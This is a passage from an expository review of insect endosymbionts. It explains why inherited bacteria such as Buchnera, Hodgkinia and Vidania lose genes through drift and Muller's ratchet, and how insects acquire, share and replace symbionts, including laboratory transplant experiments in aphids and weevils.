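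Feather-eating lice are an unusually good test of how predictable this is. Boyd, James and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria*, compared 34 lineages of *Sodalis* from dove lice. Most of these lice had acquired their bacteria separately, from very similar bacterial ancestors, and all of them eat feathers, which are rich in amino acids but lack some vitamins. Every lineage had lost its complete pathways for making amino acids but kept the genes for making two B vitamins, folate and biotin. Chance mattered more where two genes did similar work, such as *mutM* and *mutY*, which both protect DNA against the same kind of damage. All but two of the symbionts lacked one of these genes, but none lacked both.

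Useful genes deteriorate too, because an inherited symbiont has a small population. Its numbers depend largely on the number of host insects, which are far scarcer than free-living bacteria. In a small population, a slightly inferior cell can by luck become the ancestor of all later cells. Biologists call such chance changes genetic drift.

*Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* gives a rule for when drift outweighs selection. The rule uses the harm a mutation does multiplied by the effective population size, which is the number of individuals that matters for chance effects. If the product is far above 10, selection determines whether the mutation spreads, and if it is far below 1, chance does. For example, a mutation that cuts reproduction by 0.01 per cent gives a product of 1,000 in a population of ten million, so selection removes it. In a population of 1,000, the product is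 0.1, and the mutation spreads or vanishes almost as if it were harmless.

Free-living bacteria can also repair such damage by taking up working genes from other cells, but a symbiont that passes only from mother to daughter rarely meets another strain. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, mention two cases that help separate the effects of this isolation from those of living inside cells. An earthworm symbiont, *Verminephrobacter*, passes to the young from both parents and still takes up foreign DNA, and its genome has not shrunk. A stinkbug symbiont, *Ishikawaella*, lives outside its host's cells but passes only through mothers, and its genome has decayed. Two cases are not conclusive, but they suggest that passing only through mothers damages a symbiont's genome more than living inside a cell does.

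### Muller's ratchet

Without gene exchange, a daughter cell has at least as many harmful mutations as its parent cell, apart from rare mutations that undo earlier ones. At any moment, some cells in the population have the fewest. If by chance none of them leaves descendants, every remaining cell has at least one more harmful mutation than they had, and the less mutated type is gone for good. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller, and each loss is a click of the ratchet. Sexual species can avoid it, because two parents with different mutations can have offspring with fewer than either.

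Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, set out the standard model, which John Haigh published in 1978. A population has *N* cells. Each new cell gains *U* harmful mutations on average, and each mutation cuts a cell's reproduction by a fraction *s*. Mutation keeps adding harmful changes while selection removes the cells that have the most. In a very large population, the two balance when the average cell carries *U/s* mutations. The number per cell then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events, in which a share exp(−*U/s*) of the cells has none. The expected number of cells free of harmful mutations is therefore:

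*N*·exp(−*U/s*)

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let *U* be 0.05, or one new harmful mutation for every 20 cells, and let *s* be 0.01, so that each mutation reduces reproduction by 1 per cent. Then *U/s* is 5, and exp(−5) is about 0.0067.

| Population | *U* | *s* | Cells free of harmful mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | About 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | About 6,700 |
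| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | About 45 |

Chance can easily wipe out seven cells but is very unlikely to wipe out 6,700. After a click, the cells with one mutation become the best class. The population settles into a new balance with about seven of them, so this class can also easily die out by chance.

Etheridge and colleagues found that the quantity *U*/(*s*·ln(*NU*)), where ln is the natural logarithm, is a better guide to the ratchet's speed than the size of the best class. Clicks of the ratchet are extremely rare when this quantity is below about 0.5 and come at a moderate rate when it is between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, they are usually so frequent that the approximation fails. The value is about 1.3 for the small population in the table and about 0.46 for the large one.

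Doubling the mutation rate raises the large population's score to about 0.87, enough to start its ratchet. Eroding genomes often lose their DNA repair genes, which can raise the mutation rate and speed up further erosion. In the dove lice, Boyd and colleagues found that the fewer genes for copying and repairing DNA a symbiont had kept, the more its DNA had changed.

### What the formula leaves out

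The formula treats every harmful mutation as equally bad and ignores mutations that reverse or make up for earlier ones. Its most serious simplification is to assume that all the cells compete in one mixed population. Symbionts are divided among thousands or millions of insects, and insects with poor symbionts leave fewer offspring, so selection among hosts can remove a mutation that competition among the bacteria would not.

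The small number of symbiont cells in each egg increases the role of luck, but it also makes the symbionts within one insect more alike and those of different insects more distinct. A bad strain then harms its own host instead of having its effects masked by better cells. Bergstrom and Pritchard, in *Germline bottlenecks and the evolutionary maintenance of mitochondrial genomes*, used a model of this kind to explain how mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of animal cells, have lasted. Mitochondria descend from bacteria and usually pass through mothers, so they face the same danger.

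Selection among hosts protects some genes better than others. O'Fallon (2008), in *Population Structure, Levels of Selection, and the Evolution of Intracellular Symbionts*, modelled symbionts that sometimes move between unrelated hosts. Below a critical rate of movement, selection could no longer remove harmful mutations. The critical rate for each gene depended on how closely the gene's effect on the microbe matched its effect on the host. This may help explain why some genes last longer than others.

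If nothing opposes the ratchet, old symbionts should keep deteriorating until they fail. Allen, Light and colleagues (2009), in *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts*, looked for signs that something slows this decline by comparing how fast one gene had changed in symbionts of different ages. The gene changed by 19 to 34 per cent per 50 million years in *Riesia*, a louse symbiont 13 to 25 million years old, but by only 1 to 2 per cent in partnerships around 100 million years old. Age accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in rates.

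Allen and colleagues concluded that selection grows stronger as harmful mutations pile up, but they could not rule out differences in population size. Some of the pattern may also be an artefact. Rates are calculated by dividing the amount of change by time, so errors in the dates can make older partnerships appear to evolve more slowly. Separate support comes from the symbionts of dove lice, in which the more a lineage's DNA had changed overall, the smaller the share of changes that altered proteins. This suggests that selection was still protecting the genes that remained.

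### The evolutionary rabbit hole

Bennett and Moran compare inherited symbiosis to a rabbit hole because an insect lineage can enter it easily but can rarely get out. The insect first gains from the microbe's nutrients. Over millions of years it also comes to rely on the microbe in other ways, because mutations that would harm the insect without the microbe do no damage while the microbe is always present. Aphids without *Buchnera*, for example, produce few or no young even when their food contains enough nutrients. An insect this dependent cannot simply drop its partner when the partner's genome decays.

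The host has to compensate for the genes its symbiont loses. In mealybugs and psyllids, two groups of sap-feeding insects, the symbionts have lost most of the genes for building their outer envelope. The insects have their own genes for this work and use them heavily in the bacteriocytes. But once the host does a job, the symbiont can lose its own genes for it without harm, and the host then depends on an even weaker partner. Bennett and Moran think this help explains why inherited symbionts have smaller genomes than disease-causing bacteria that also live only in hosts, since hosts do not evolve to help bacteria that make them sick.

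Competition among the bacteria adds to the decay. A mutant that multiplies faster but makes fewer nutrients can take over inside one insect and enter more of its eggs, even if that insect has fewer young. Selection among hosts limits how far such mutants spread. Bennett and Moran expect insects to evolve further controls on the bacteria in response, though evidence for this arms race is still limited.

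The damage can also limit where the insect can live. Even in cool conditions, *Buchnera* makes as much GroEL, a protein that helps other proteins hold their shape, as the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* does under extreme heat. This partly offsets the effect of its unstable proteins but uses energy, and *Buchnera* still dies at temperatures that aphids can survive. The damage can restrict the insect's diet too. Some aphids live in galls, swellings they cause on plants, where the sap is probably richer. Their *Buchnera* has lost the pathways for making some nutrients, and the aphids may no longer be able to return to poorer sap.

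According to Bennett and Moran, insects usually escape dependence on a decaying partner by adding or substituting a new microbe, which then begins to decay too. They think the old partner's decline is a likely reason for adding a new one, and that it may also drive some insects to extinction. But they acknowledge that most of these partnerships are millions of years old and that the groups that have them are rich in species, so new species must often have formed faster than old ones died out.

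### *Hodgkinia* breaks into pieces

The cicada symbiont *Hodgkinia* has declined in an unusual way. In some cicadas, a single *Hodgkinia* lineage has split into several kinds of cell, each with only some of the original genes. This can happen without benefiting the insect. If one cell line loses a gene for making histidine and another loses a gene for making a vitamin, the cicada still gets both products, but it now needs both lines, where one used to be enough.

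Species of the South American genus *Tettigades* have one to six of these lineages, and the North American periodical cicadas, *Magicicada*, may have dozens. Some lineages are more than 100 times rarer than others in the same insect, so an egg that received only a small random sample could miss one.

Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas*, used simulations to estimate how many *Hodgkinia* cells a mother would have to provide. In *Tettigades chilensis*, which has six *Hodgkinia* lineages, she would have to provide more than 500 for every egg to get at least one cell of each lineage, and more than 8,000 if an egg needs at least 50 of each.

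The team then examined five or six eggs from each of four species. They counted the bacteria in one microscope slice through each egg's symbiont ball and used the size of the ball to estimate the total. *Tettigades ulnaria*, which has a single *Hodgkinia* lineage, put an average of 4,889 *Hodgkinia* cells into each egg. *Tettigades chilensis* put in about 12,000, and the periodical cicada *Magicicada septendecim* 30,154. *Sulcia*, the partner that has not split, showed no such rise. *Magicicada* eggs had the fewest *Sulcia* cells, 2,572 on average.

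The sixfold difference fits the idea that cicadas compensate by sending more cells. Genetic tests of eggs from two *Tettigades* species also found every known lineage in every egg. But only *Magicicada* differed clearly from the other species in its *Hodgkinia* count, so the trend depends heavily on that one kind of cicada. Campbell and colleagues propose that the extra bacteria burden the mother, but their counts don't measure any resulting loss of eggs or growth.

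A microbe that demands more from its host while supplying the same nutrients seems likely to be replaced, and fungi have replaced *Hodgkinia* in several cicada lineages. But periodical cicadas still have *Hodgkinia*, even though theirs is among the most fragmented known. Fragmentation may make replacement beneficial even when no substitute is available.

### Does decay come before the newcomer?

Planthoppers, a large group of sap-feeding insects, allow a broader test. Their ancestors had two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, which planthoppers have passed down for about 263 million years. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, sequenced DNA from 149 species in 19 families. They found *Vidania* in 87 species, usually together with *Sulcia*. Every species that lacked both bacteria had a fungus from a group that kills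 insects.

In most planthoppers the two old bacteria lost genes slowly, but a few branches were very different. The ancestral *Vidania* had at least 169 genes with known functions, including those for making seven amino acids. In *Malenia bosnica* and a species of *Saccharosydne*, whose branches separated about 263 million years ago, its genome has shrunk to between 50,000 and 52,500 DNA letters, with only 62 and 68 protein-coding genes of known function. These are the smallest bacterial genomes known, not counting mitochondria and similar cell parts. Both have lost the pathways for six of the seven amino acids and kept the one for phenylalanine, which insects turn into tyrosine for their shells.

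The worst losses coincide with other changes in the insects' lives, whereas the ratchet alone should have scattered them among the planthoppers or made them follow the age of the branches. *Malenia* and *Saccharosydne* each have an additional bacterium with nearly complete sets of genes for making amino acids. *Malenia* also belongs to a family whose young feed on fungi instead of sap. *Meenoplus skotinophilus*, another planthopper with a much-reduced *Vidania*, lives in caves. Michalik and colleagues conclude that large losses in already tiny genomes are more likely to reflect such changes than a random build-up of damage.

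Once a second microbe makes an amino acid, or the insect's food contains enough of it, a mutation that breaks the old symbiont's pathway no longer harms the insect. The decay would then be a result of the newcomer's arrival, which reverses the usual explanation. For example, Gil and Latorre report that the cedar aphid's *Buchnera* has kept only the first step of the pathway for tryptophan, an essential amino acid, while its companion *Serratia* has the genes for the missing steps. The aphid now needs both bacteria to make tryptophan, although researchers first suspected that the "healthier" *Serratia* was replacing *Buchnera*.

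The survey, like the cicada family trees, could not establish the order of events. In most relatives of *Malenia*, the researchers found no substitutes for many of the lost genes, and in *Meenoplus* they found none for the nine missing pathways. Microbes that fill these gaps might live in tissues the team did not sequence, or the insects' food might supply the missing nutrients. Some of the bacteria the team did find, including the one in *Malenia*, probably live in the gut and may be less dependable partners than bacteria inherited through the egg.

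An insect cannot survive the complete loss of a pathway it needs unless it already has another source of the product. When *Vidania* lost six of its pathways, the insect must therefore already have had another source of each product or have stopped needing it. By contrast, enzymes that become slightly less efficient over millions of years could leave the insect short of nutrients, and so make a new microbe useful, long before any pathway disappears. Genome surveys detect missing genes much better than slightly worse enzymes, so they probably reveal more of the decay that follows a new microbe's arrival than of the decay that precedes it.

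A change of diet could also end a partnership even if the microbe still did its job. In *Parallel evolution of Bacteroidota as long-term endosymbionts of insects*, Choi, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied scale insects, which have acquired symbionts from one group of bacteria at least ten times. Some scale insects drink sap, and others feed on the contents of plant cells, a more balanced food. Choi and colleagues suggest that a move to cell contents may have let some lineages lose their symbionts, and that a later return to sap favoured acquiring new ones.

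### Small genomes that last

A symbiont can persist for a long time with a tiny genome. *Sulcia* has had a very small genome for much of its history and still lives in most cicadas and many planthoppers. The smallest mitochondrial genomes code for only two proteins, and the host cell supplies everything else. Bennett and Moran think mitochondria have avoided the harmful decay seen in other symbionts mainly because the host's genes control how they multiply. Selection in the female line also keeps many damaged mitochondria out of the next generation.

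The two smallest *Vidania* genomes may be near a stable minimum, since they shrank separately and ended up with almost the same genes. However, in some planthoppers with a much-reduced *Vidania*, the cells that house it looked partly degenerated under the microscope. Michalik and colleagues think such a partnership could settle into a new stable state, decline until the host dies out, become unnecessary after a change of diet, or end in replacement.

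In at least five planthopper lineages, *Sulcia* disappeared and *Vidania* stayed, even though *Vidania* has lost genes faster, so the most eroded partner does not always go first. The ancestral *Sulcia* of planthoppers had pathways for three amino acids, compared with seven for *Vidania*. In cicadas, where *Sulcia* makes eight amino acids and *Hodgkinia* makes two, fungi replaced *Hodgkinia*. In both insect groups, the microbe that disappeared was the one with fewer amino acids to replace, though two groups are too few to establish a rule.

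## How does a newcomer take over without the insect dying in between?

An aphid without *Buchnera* leaves no young, so a line of aphids that lost the bacterium and went a generation without a substitute would die out. Yet two groups of aphids have replaced it completely. The usual explanation is that the new microbe was already living in the insect and feeding it when the old one disappeared. Biologists can check parts of this explanation in living insects that have both an old partner and a newer one.

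### Four conditions

Krüsemer and colleagues set out four conditions for replacing a symbiont that lives inside an insect's cells:

1. The newcomer colonises the host and persists there.
2. It passes efficiently to the host's offspring.
3. The old symbiont disappears.
4. The newcomer comes to give a net benefit, helping the host more than it harms it, and takes over the old symbiont's role.

If an insect cannot live without its symbiont, a newcomer must supply what the insect needs from that symbiont before the symbiont is lost. A bacterium that protects aphids from parasitic wasps may help them a lot, but an aphid with this bacterium and no *Buchnera* still lacks essential amino acids. Most proteins need nearly all the amino acids, so a shortage of one can stop growth even if the others are plentiful.

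Insects that depend less on their symbiont can survive the opposite order. Krüsemer and colleagues think this is most likely when the newcomer drives out the old symbiont and the host can manage for a while without help from either. The saw-toothed grain beetle is such a host, and when they infected it in the laboratory, the newcomer met the first three conditions but not the fourth. A microbe that outcompetes its rival does not necessarily benefit the host. *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs* reports that strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* outcompeted a stinkbug's native symbiont but did much less for the insect's reproduction.

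Many family lines may lose the old symbiont before they have a working substitute, and die out. The species still survives if at least one line has a substitute in time and its descendants spread.

### The proposed route

In the usual account, some members of the species already carry a second microbe, which may be a facultative symbiont or a parasite that has become mild. The old symbiont then loses a gene it needs to make some nutrient. Insects that carry the second microbe survive because it makes that nutrient, and from then on they need both. Each microbe can then lose genes that the other still has. If the second microbe can make everything the insect needs, the old symbiont may eventually disappear without harming the insect.

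Aphids are a good group for testing the early steps because they carry many microbes that could become partners. In *Co-obligate symbioses have repeatedly evolved across aphids*, Manzano-Marín, Coeur d'acier and colleagues (2023) searched for bacteria in 223 aphid samples from 147 species. They found *Serratia symbiotica*, which pea aphids can live without, in 77 samples from seven subfamilies. Four other groups, *Hamiltonella*, *Wolbachia*, *Fukatsuia* and relatives of *Sodalis*, each appeared in 15 to 23 samples. Such bacteria can persist without feeding the aphid, for example by protecting it from heat or wasps, as some strains of *Serratia* do.

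The team also sequenced the symbionts of 25 aphid species and reanalysed 20 published symbiont genomes. Aphids had come to need a second bacterium alongside *Buchnera* at least six separate times. Most of the newcomers came from groups that also include facultative symbionts, as expected under the proposed route. The researchers estimate that at least 11.4 per cent of aphid species may depend on two symbionts.

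Researchers had inferred mainly from genes that some aphids depend on a second bacterium as well as *Buchnera*. In these species, *Buchnera* could no longer make a nutrient, and a second bacterium found in every sample usually could. Monnin, Jackson and colleagues (2020) tested this dependence directly in *Parallel evolution in the integration of a co-obligate aphid symbiosis*. They used antibiotics to remove *Serratia* from two species of *Periphyllus* aphid without reducing their *Buchnera*, and the treated aphids had significantly fewer offspring over their lifetimes. The treatment had no significant effect on pea aphids, which carry *Serratia* as a facultative symbiont, or on a species without *Serratia*, so the antibiotics themselves probably didn't cause the drop.

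### A few lost genes are enough

The survey suggests that aphids come to need a second bacterium when *Buchnera* loses a few particular genes, most often those for making riboflavin (vitamin B2) and next most often biotin (vitamin B7). On the branch leading to the walnut aphid *Panaphis juglandis*, *Buchnera* lost only 18 genes, but eight of them helped make essential amino acids or B vitamins. This aphid now also has *Serratia*.

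Even much larger gene losses don't always make an aphid need a new partner. In the subfamily Phyllaphidinae and several relatives of the walnut aphid, *Buchnera*'s genome is about as small as in many aphids with two symbionts. These aphids still manage with *Buchnera* alone, because the lost genes were not the ones that make their nutrients. Genome size is therefore a poor guide to how close a symbiont is to being supplemented or replaced.

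Manzano-Marín and colleagues also argue that the second bacterium does not cause *Buchnera* to decay. *Buchnera* has kept losing genes even in aphids that need no other symbiont. In the largest subfamily, the Aphidinae, 56 per cent of the 101 samples contained at least one facultative symbiont, yet the team found no sign that any of these aphids had come to depend on it. Their argument conflicts with the idea, drawn from planthoppers and the cedar aphid, that a newcomer lets the old partner deteriorate.

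Rouil, Manzano-Marin and colleagues, in *Coevolution and synchronized evolutionary rates in aphid dual endosymbiosis*, looked for such an effect in aphids that depend on both *Buchnera* and *Serratia*. If *Serratia* had made some of *Buchnera*'s genes unnecessary, selection should have weakened on the genes that both bacteria still have. They found no evidence that selection had weakened. But they studied established partnerships, and selection could have weakened briefly when *Serratia* first became common, on genes that *Buchnera* has since lost.

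The two views are easier to reconcile if aphids did not reliably inherit the newcomer at first. If half the aphids in a population carry a newcomer that makes riboflavin, a mutation that stops *Buchnera* from making the vitamin still harms the other half, and selection keeps removing it. The mutation can spread with little harm only when nearly all the aphids in a line carry the newcomer. The newcomer might then have had little effect on *Buchnera*'s general decay but still have let aphids survive one loss that would otherwise have killed them.

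In some aphids, the second bacterium does not seem to make up for what *Buchnera* has lost. The sycamore aphid's *Buchnera* has lost its genes for making histidine, and the *Sodalis*-like bacterium beside it does not replace them. Manzano-Marín and colleagues suggest that the aphid may have acquired suitable genes of its own or may get enough histidine from its food. They think an undetected third symbiont is less likely, because older microscopy had found only two kinds of bacteria. It is therefore not safe to assume that another microbe made up for every loss.

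### Sharing the work

Monnin and colleagues propose that the sharing develops in a predictable order: *Buchnera* first loses the riboflavin pathway, then loses metabolically demanding amino acid pathways, such as the one for tryptophan, some 30 to 60 million years later, when the aphid has long depended on *Serratia*. They based the timing on a comparison of *Periphyllus* and another old group with two apparently younger partnerships, in the aphids *Microlophium carnosum* and *Aphis urticata*. Manzano-Marín and colleagues dispute both of the younger cases and left them out of their survey. The survey results still fit the general order, because *Buchnera* had kept most of its amino acid pathways even where the second bacterium supplied vitamins.

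Each bacterium may have only part of a pathway, as with tryptophan in the cedar aphid. In *Anoecia* aphids, a relative of *Fukatsuia* has two of the enzymes for the late steps in making biotin, and *Buchnera* has the enzyme for the last step. Two symbionts may also compete for what the host gives them. Krüsemer and colleagues cite computer models of whitefly metabolism in which a facultative bacterium, *Hamiltonella*, takes nutrients the old symbiont needs to grow, so the insect gets less of what that symbiont makes.

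Sharing keeps the insect alive, but it can also make a complete replacement harder. *Buchnera*'s partners have usually lost most of their own genes for making essential amino acids, because *Buchnera* was already supplying those amino acids, and so could not take over if *Buchnera* disappeared. A newcomer is probably best able to replace the old symbiont completely soon after it arrives, while it still has most of its genes.

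The aphid *Lachnus tropicalis* seems to be at this early stage with its second partner, *Serratia*. One lineage of *Serratia* probably replaced another as the aphid's genus split into species (Nozaki, Kobayashi and Shigenobu, 2024, *パートナーの置換と進化*, "Partner replacement and evolution"). The current *Serratia* lives in the aphid's symbiont cells and passes from mother to young. Its genome is 2.88 million DNA letters long, compared with 0.43 million for the *Buchnera* beside it. It still has many amino acid genes, so it has not yet settled into the narrow role that older second partners have.

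### *Cinara* aphids: bacteria that exchanged genes

In *Cinara*, a genus of aphids that feed on conifers, the second partner has changed several times while *Buchnera* has stayed. *Serial horizontal transfer of vitamin-biosynthetic genes* (Manzano-Marín, Coeur d'acier and colleagues, 2019) covers nine species whose second partner is *Erwinia*. The closest known relatives of this partner live on plants, and some cause plant diseases. Aphids can swallow such bacteria as they feed. In an older experiment that the paper cites, a disease-causing *Erwinia* survived in apple aphids for at least 72 hours. A future partner can therefore come from the insect's food as well as from its existing symbionts.

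The family trees of *Erwinia*, *Buchnera* and the aphids match, so the ancestor of all nine species probably acquired *Erwinia* once and passed it on. The group is roughly 20 to 30 million years old. *Erwinia* lives in its own bacteriocytes, next to those of *Buchnera*. Its genome has shrunk to about 1.1 million letters, compared with around four or five million in its free-living relatives. It can no longer make any essential amino acids, but it makes riboflavin and biotin, which *Buchnera* cannot make alone. In seven of the nine species it also makes thiamin (vitamin B1).

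*Erwinia* got some of the genes for this work from another bacterium. Eleven of its genes, three for biotin and eight for thiamin, are most closely related to genes in *Sodalis* and its relatives, and *Erwinia* has no versions of them from its own ancestors. The researchers think it acquired them from a *Sodalis*-like bacterium in the same aphid, and that these genes helped it replace an earlier second partner. They found no *Sodalis* in any of the samples, so if the donor once lived in these aphids, it has since disappeared.

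If so, the genes are a trace of an overlap that ended millions of years ago. The evidence is inconclusive because relatives of *Sodalis* probably also live in plants, where the two bacteria could have met before *Erwinia* entered an aphid.

A later gene transfer almost certainly happened inside an aphid, because the *Erwinia* involved lives only in aphids. Two of the nine species, *Cinara curvipes* and *Cinara curtihirsuta*, have a third necessary bacterium, *Hamiltonella*. It carries most of the thiamin genes that *Erwinia* has in the other seven species but has lost in these two. A piece of mobile DNA in *Erwinia* also appears to have come from *Hamiltonella*.

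*Hamiltonella*, the newcomer, took over much of *Erwinia*'s job but did not receive the gene for the last step in making the active form of thiamin, a gene that *Erwinia* still has. These aphids now seem to need *Buchnera* for amino acids, *Erwinia* for biotin and the last step of thiamin production, and *Hamiltonella* for the earlier steps.

### Adelgids: the older partner is not always the main one

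Adelgids are small relatives of aphids that feed only on conifers. In most sap-feeding insects with two symbionts, the older one makes most of the essential amino acids and the newer one fills the gaps. *Transitional genomes and nutritional role reversals identified for dual symbionts of adelgids* (Dial, Weglarz and colleagues, 2021) compares the symbionts of five adelgid lineages, four of which were sequenced for the study. Both the older and the newer partners had changed repeatedly, and so had the division of work between them.

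| Adelgid lineage | Probable older partner | Probable newer partner | Which makes more of the essential amino acids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine | *Annandia* | *Hartigia* | Older |
| Hemlock | *Annandia* | *Pseudomonas* | About equal |
| Fir | *Ecksteinia* | *Steffania* | Newer |
| Douglas fir | *Vallotia* | *Gillettellia* | Older |
| Larch | *Profftia* | *Vallotia* | Newer |

A symbiont can have a very small role and still be essential. In the larch lineage, *Profftia* cannot make any essential amino acid on its own. Its partner *Vallotia* makes most of them but relies on *Profftia* for the first steps of tryptophan production and for chorismate, a starting material for two amino acids.

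Dial and colleagues think the common ancestor of the larch and Douglas fir lineages had *Profftia* first and then acquired *Vallotia*. In the Douglas fir lineage, *Gillettellia* later replaced *Profftia*. If *Profftia* already contributed as little then as it does in larch adelgids today, *Vallotia* was supplying most of the nutrients and *Gillettellia* had little to replace. *Gillettellia* does carry out the first steps of tryptophan production, as *Profftia* does in the larch lineage.

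This history depends on which symbiont is older. Dial and colleagues judged that largely by how far each genome had decayed, and so reversed their earlier view that *Vallotia* was older than *Profftia*. They acknowledge that the difference in decay may not be due to age alone. For example, if fewer *Profftia* cells enter each egg, chance could have damaged its genome faster.

Dial and colleagues suggest that the insects' changing diet drives the turnover. Adelgids with a full life cycle alternate between galls on spruce, where the food is rich, and another conifer, where most species drink poorer sap. While the food is rich, either symbiont can lose useful genes with little immediate harm. On poorer sap, the insect then needs another source of what those genes provided. The idea fits the varied division of work between symbionts, but the genomes do not show what the insects were eating when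 each gene was lost, or how they survived each change of symbiont. The researchers also cannot say whether any adelgid ever housed three symbionts at once.

### What the host has to change

The insect has evolved support to make up for the genes its old symbiont lost. A newcomer that still has those genes may not need that support, or the support may be wrong for it.

*Symbiont replacements reset the co-evolutionary relationship between insects and their heritable bacteria* (Mao and Bennett, 2020) compares two leafhoppers. The aster leafhopper still has the two ancient partners of its group, *Sulcia* and *Nasuia*. The glassy-winged sharpshooter has kept *Sulcia*, but *Baumannia* has replaced *Nasuia*. *Baumannia*'s genome is about 686,000 DNA letters long, roughly six times as long as *Nasuia*'s.

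Some of the genes the insects use to support their symbionts came from other bacteria, some were extra copies of the insects' own genes, and others originally served the mitochondria. The sharpshooter had fewer ways of supporting basic bacterial functions than the aster leafhopper. It gave *Baumannia* limited support, suited to what that bacterium could not do for itself. It also lacked some of the genes that the aster leafhopper uses to support *Nasuia* and its *Sulcia*, which is more reduced than the sharpshooter's.

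This suggests how an insect can take on a new partner before it has evolved ways to support it. A newcomer with a large genome can sustain itself at first, and the host can adapt as the newcomer loses genes. But with only two species to compare, it is hard to tell which support genes the sharpshooter lost after the replacement and which the aster leafhopper gained later, as its own symbionts decayed.

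Special housing may also develop after the insect has come to depend on the newcomer. The aphid *Cinara tujafilina* needs its *Serratia*, which has a moderately reduced genome and is not confined to its own bacteriocytes, the cells that house symbionts. In the related *Cinara cedri*, *Serratia* has a much smaller genome and has bacteriocytes to itself. Monnin and colleagues found a large organ for *Serratia* in *Periphyllus* aphids, and in *Periphyllus hirticornis* they counted about 512 copies of the bacterium's genome for each copy of the aphid's. A newcomer that depends less on special housing can become useful sooner.

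### Where biologists have seen the overlap

Researchers have seen old and new partners living together, and aphids with *Buchnera* and *Serratia* are the best-studied example. In *Sulcia symbiont of the leafhopper Macrosteles laevis*, Kobiałka, Michalik and colleagues (2015) found that this leafhopper carries a third bacterium, *Arsenophonus*, alongside the ancient pair *Sulcia* and *Nasuia*. *Arsenophonus* lives inside some of the *Sulcia* cells, and all three bacteria pass to the next generation through the eggs. The leafhopper therefore meets the first two conditions for a replacement, but the presence of *Arsenophonus* in the eggs does not show that it feeds the insect.

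The final step, the disappearance of the old partner, is much harder to find. In insects with two partners, the newer one is usually the one replaced. Psyllids have kept the bacterium *Carsonella* for about 250 million years while their second symbionts have come and gone. In some spittlebugs, a relative of *Sodalis* replaced the bacterium *Zinderia*, and the older *Sulcia* stayed. Because one supplier kept working throughout in these insects, the newcomer had less to supply. The old partner and its replacement may still have had to overlap, because the remaining supplier did not provide everything the insect needed.

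In the two groups of aphids that lost *Buchnera* completely, no known species is a clear intermediate between the old symbiont and the new one. The aphid genus *Geopemphigus* now has a bacterium from the Bacteroidetes, but Manzano-Marín and colleagues found none from that group in the three related aphids they sampled. The tribe Cerataphidini comes closer to providing an intermediate, because some members have lost *Buchnera* and carry a fungus, while *Ceratovacuna japonica* depends on both *Buchnera* and *Arsenophonus*. *Evolution of multi-partner symbiotic systems in the Cerataphidini tribe* reports that *Buchnera*'s genome has shrunk in this tribe and that its companion symbionts have often changed. The companions found so far are bacteria, however. An aphid that depends on both *Buchnera* and a fungus would be better evidence for how the fungus took over.

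Researchers have only inferred the overlap in cicadas, because none of the species examined has both *Hodgkinia* and a fungus. That absence is weak evidence against an overlap if it was brief. If, to use invented numbers, each cicada lineage changed partner once every 50 million years and the overlap lasted 100,000 years, about one species in 500 would have both partners at any moment. A survey of 37 species, the number researchers had sorted by symbiont in 2024, would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including such a species.

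## Can a replacement be produced in the laboratory?

Biologists have carried out parts of a symbiont replacement in living insects. They have kept aphids reproducing without their symbiont *Buchnera*, put an engineered bacterium into weevils, and seen a newcomer eliminate a beetle's ancient symbiont within three generations. None of these experiments produced a complete replacement, in which an unrelated newcomer eliminates the old symbiont and serves the insect as well as the old one did.

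### Aphids: a substitute already in the body

Pea aphids normally become sterile when they lose *Buchnera*. Koga, Tsuchida and Fukatsu (2003), in *Changing partners in an obligate symbiosis*, found an exception in aphids that also carried a facultative bacterium, *Serratia symbiotica*. When the team eliminated *Buchnera* from these aphids, the insects survived and reproduced, and *Serratia* lived in the bacteriocytes that *Buchnera* normally occupies.

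*Serratia* rescued aphids that had lost *Buchnera*, but a later study, *Arsenophonus Interacts with Buchnera to Improve Growth Performance of Aphids*, describes the compensation as partial. In aphids that still had *Buchnera*, *Serratia* suppressed it, and the insects grew and reproduced less well.

The researchers removed *Buchnera* themselves, so *Serratia* did not cause that loss. Such experiments need a treatment that kills one bacterium and spares the other. In *Selective elimination of aphid endosymbionts*, Koga, Tsuchida and colleagues tested how well various antibiotic doses do this in pea aphids with both bacteria.

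Nancy Moran and Yueli Yun (2015) replaced one strain of *Buchnera* with another. They used the short period when the mother's bacteria float free in her body before entering the embryos. They kept the recipient aphids at 35 °C for four hours, which reduced the insects' own *Buchnera*, and then injected a genetically distinct strain from another pea aphid. The transplant showed that at least one strain makes its host tolerant of heat, according to *Always and Forever*, a University of Texas at Austin news article about the work.

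The new strain was also *Buchnera*, so it already had the genes for feeding an aphid. This makes the experiment a poor model for replacement by an unrelated microbe. It does suggest that an aphid could exchange a heat-sensitive partner for a hardier one if the two strains came into contact, which would rarely happen in nature.

*Fidelity in co-diversified symbiosis* describes a similar exchange between species. Tortoise beetles need the bacterium *Stammera capleta* to digest their food, and mothers supply it in small spheres attached to their eggs. The researchers could give one beetle species the *Stammera* of another by manipulating the spheres.

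### Grain weevils: a bacterium that leaks tyrosine

Replacing a symbiont with a different species of microbe is harder, because the new microbe has no history of feeding the insect. *Rational engineering of a synthetic insect-bacterial mutualism* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to create such a partnership in the maize weevil, *Sitophilus zeamais*. The researchers used *Sodalis praecaptivus*, a free-living relative of the weevil's own symbiont, *Sodalis pierantonius*. Their strain, HS, came from an injured man's hand, and they gave it a gene for a red fluorescent protein so that infected insects would glow.

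Weevils injected as adults did not pass the bacterium to their offspring. Of 33 injected adults, 28 became infected, but none of the 30 offspring tested carried the bacterium. Microscopy showed that it had stuck to the outside of the ovaries without getting in. The team therefore injected eggs from weevils that had already lost their native symbiont to antibiotics. In one batch of 96 eggs, 38 died during preparation, 29 produced larvae and six became adults, all of them infected.

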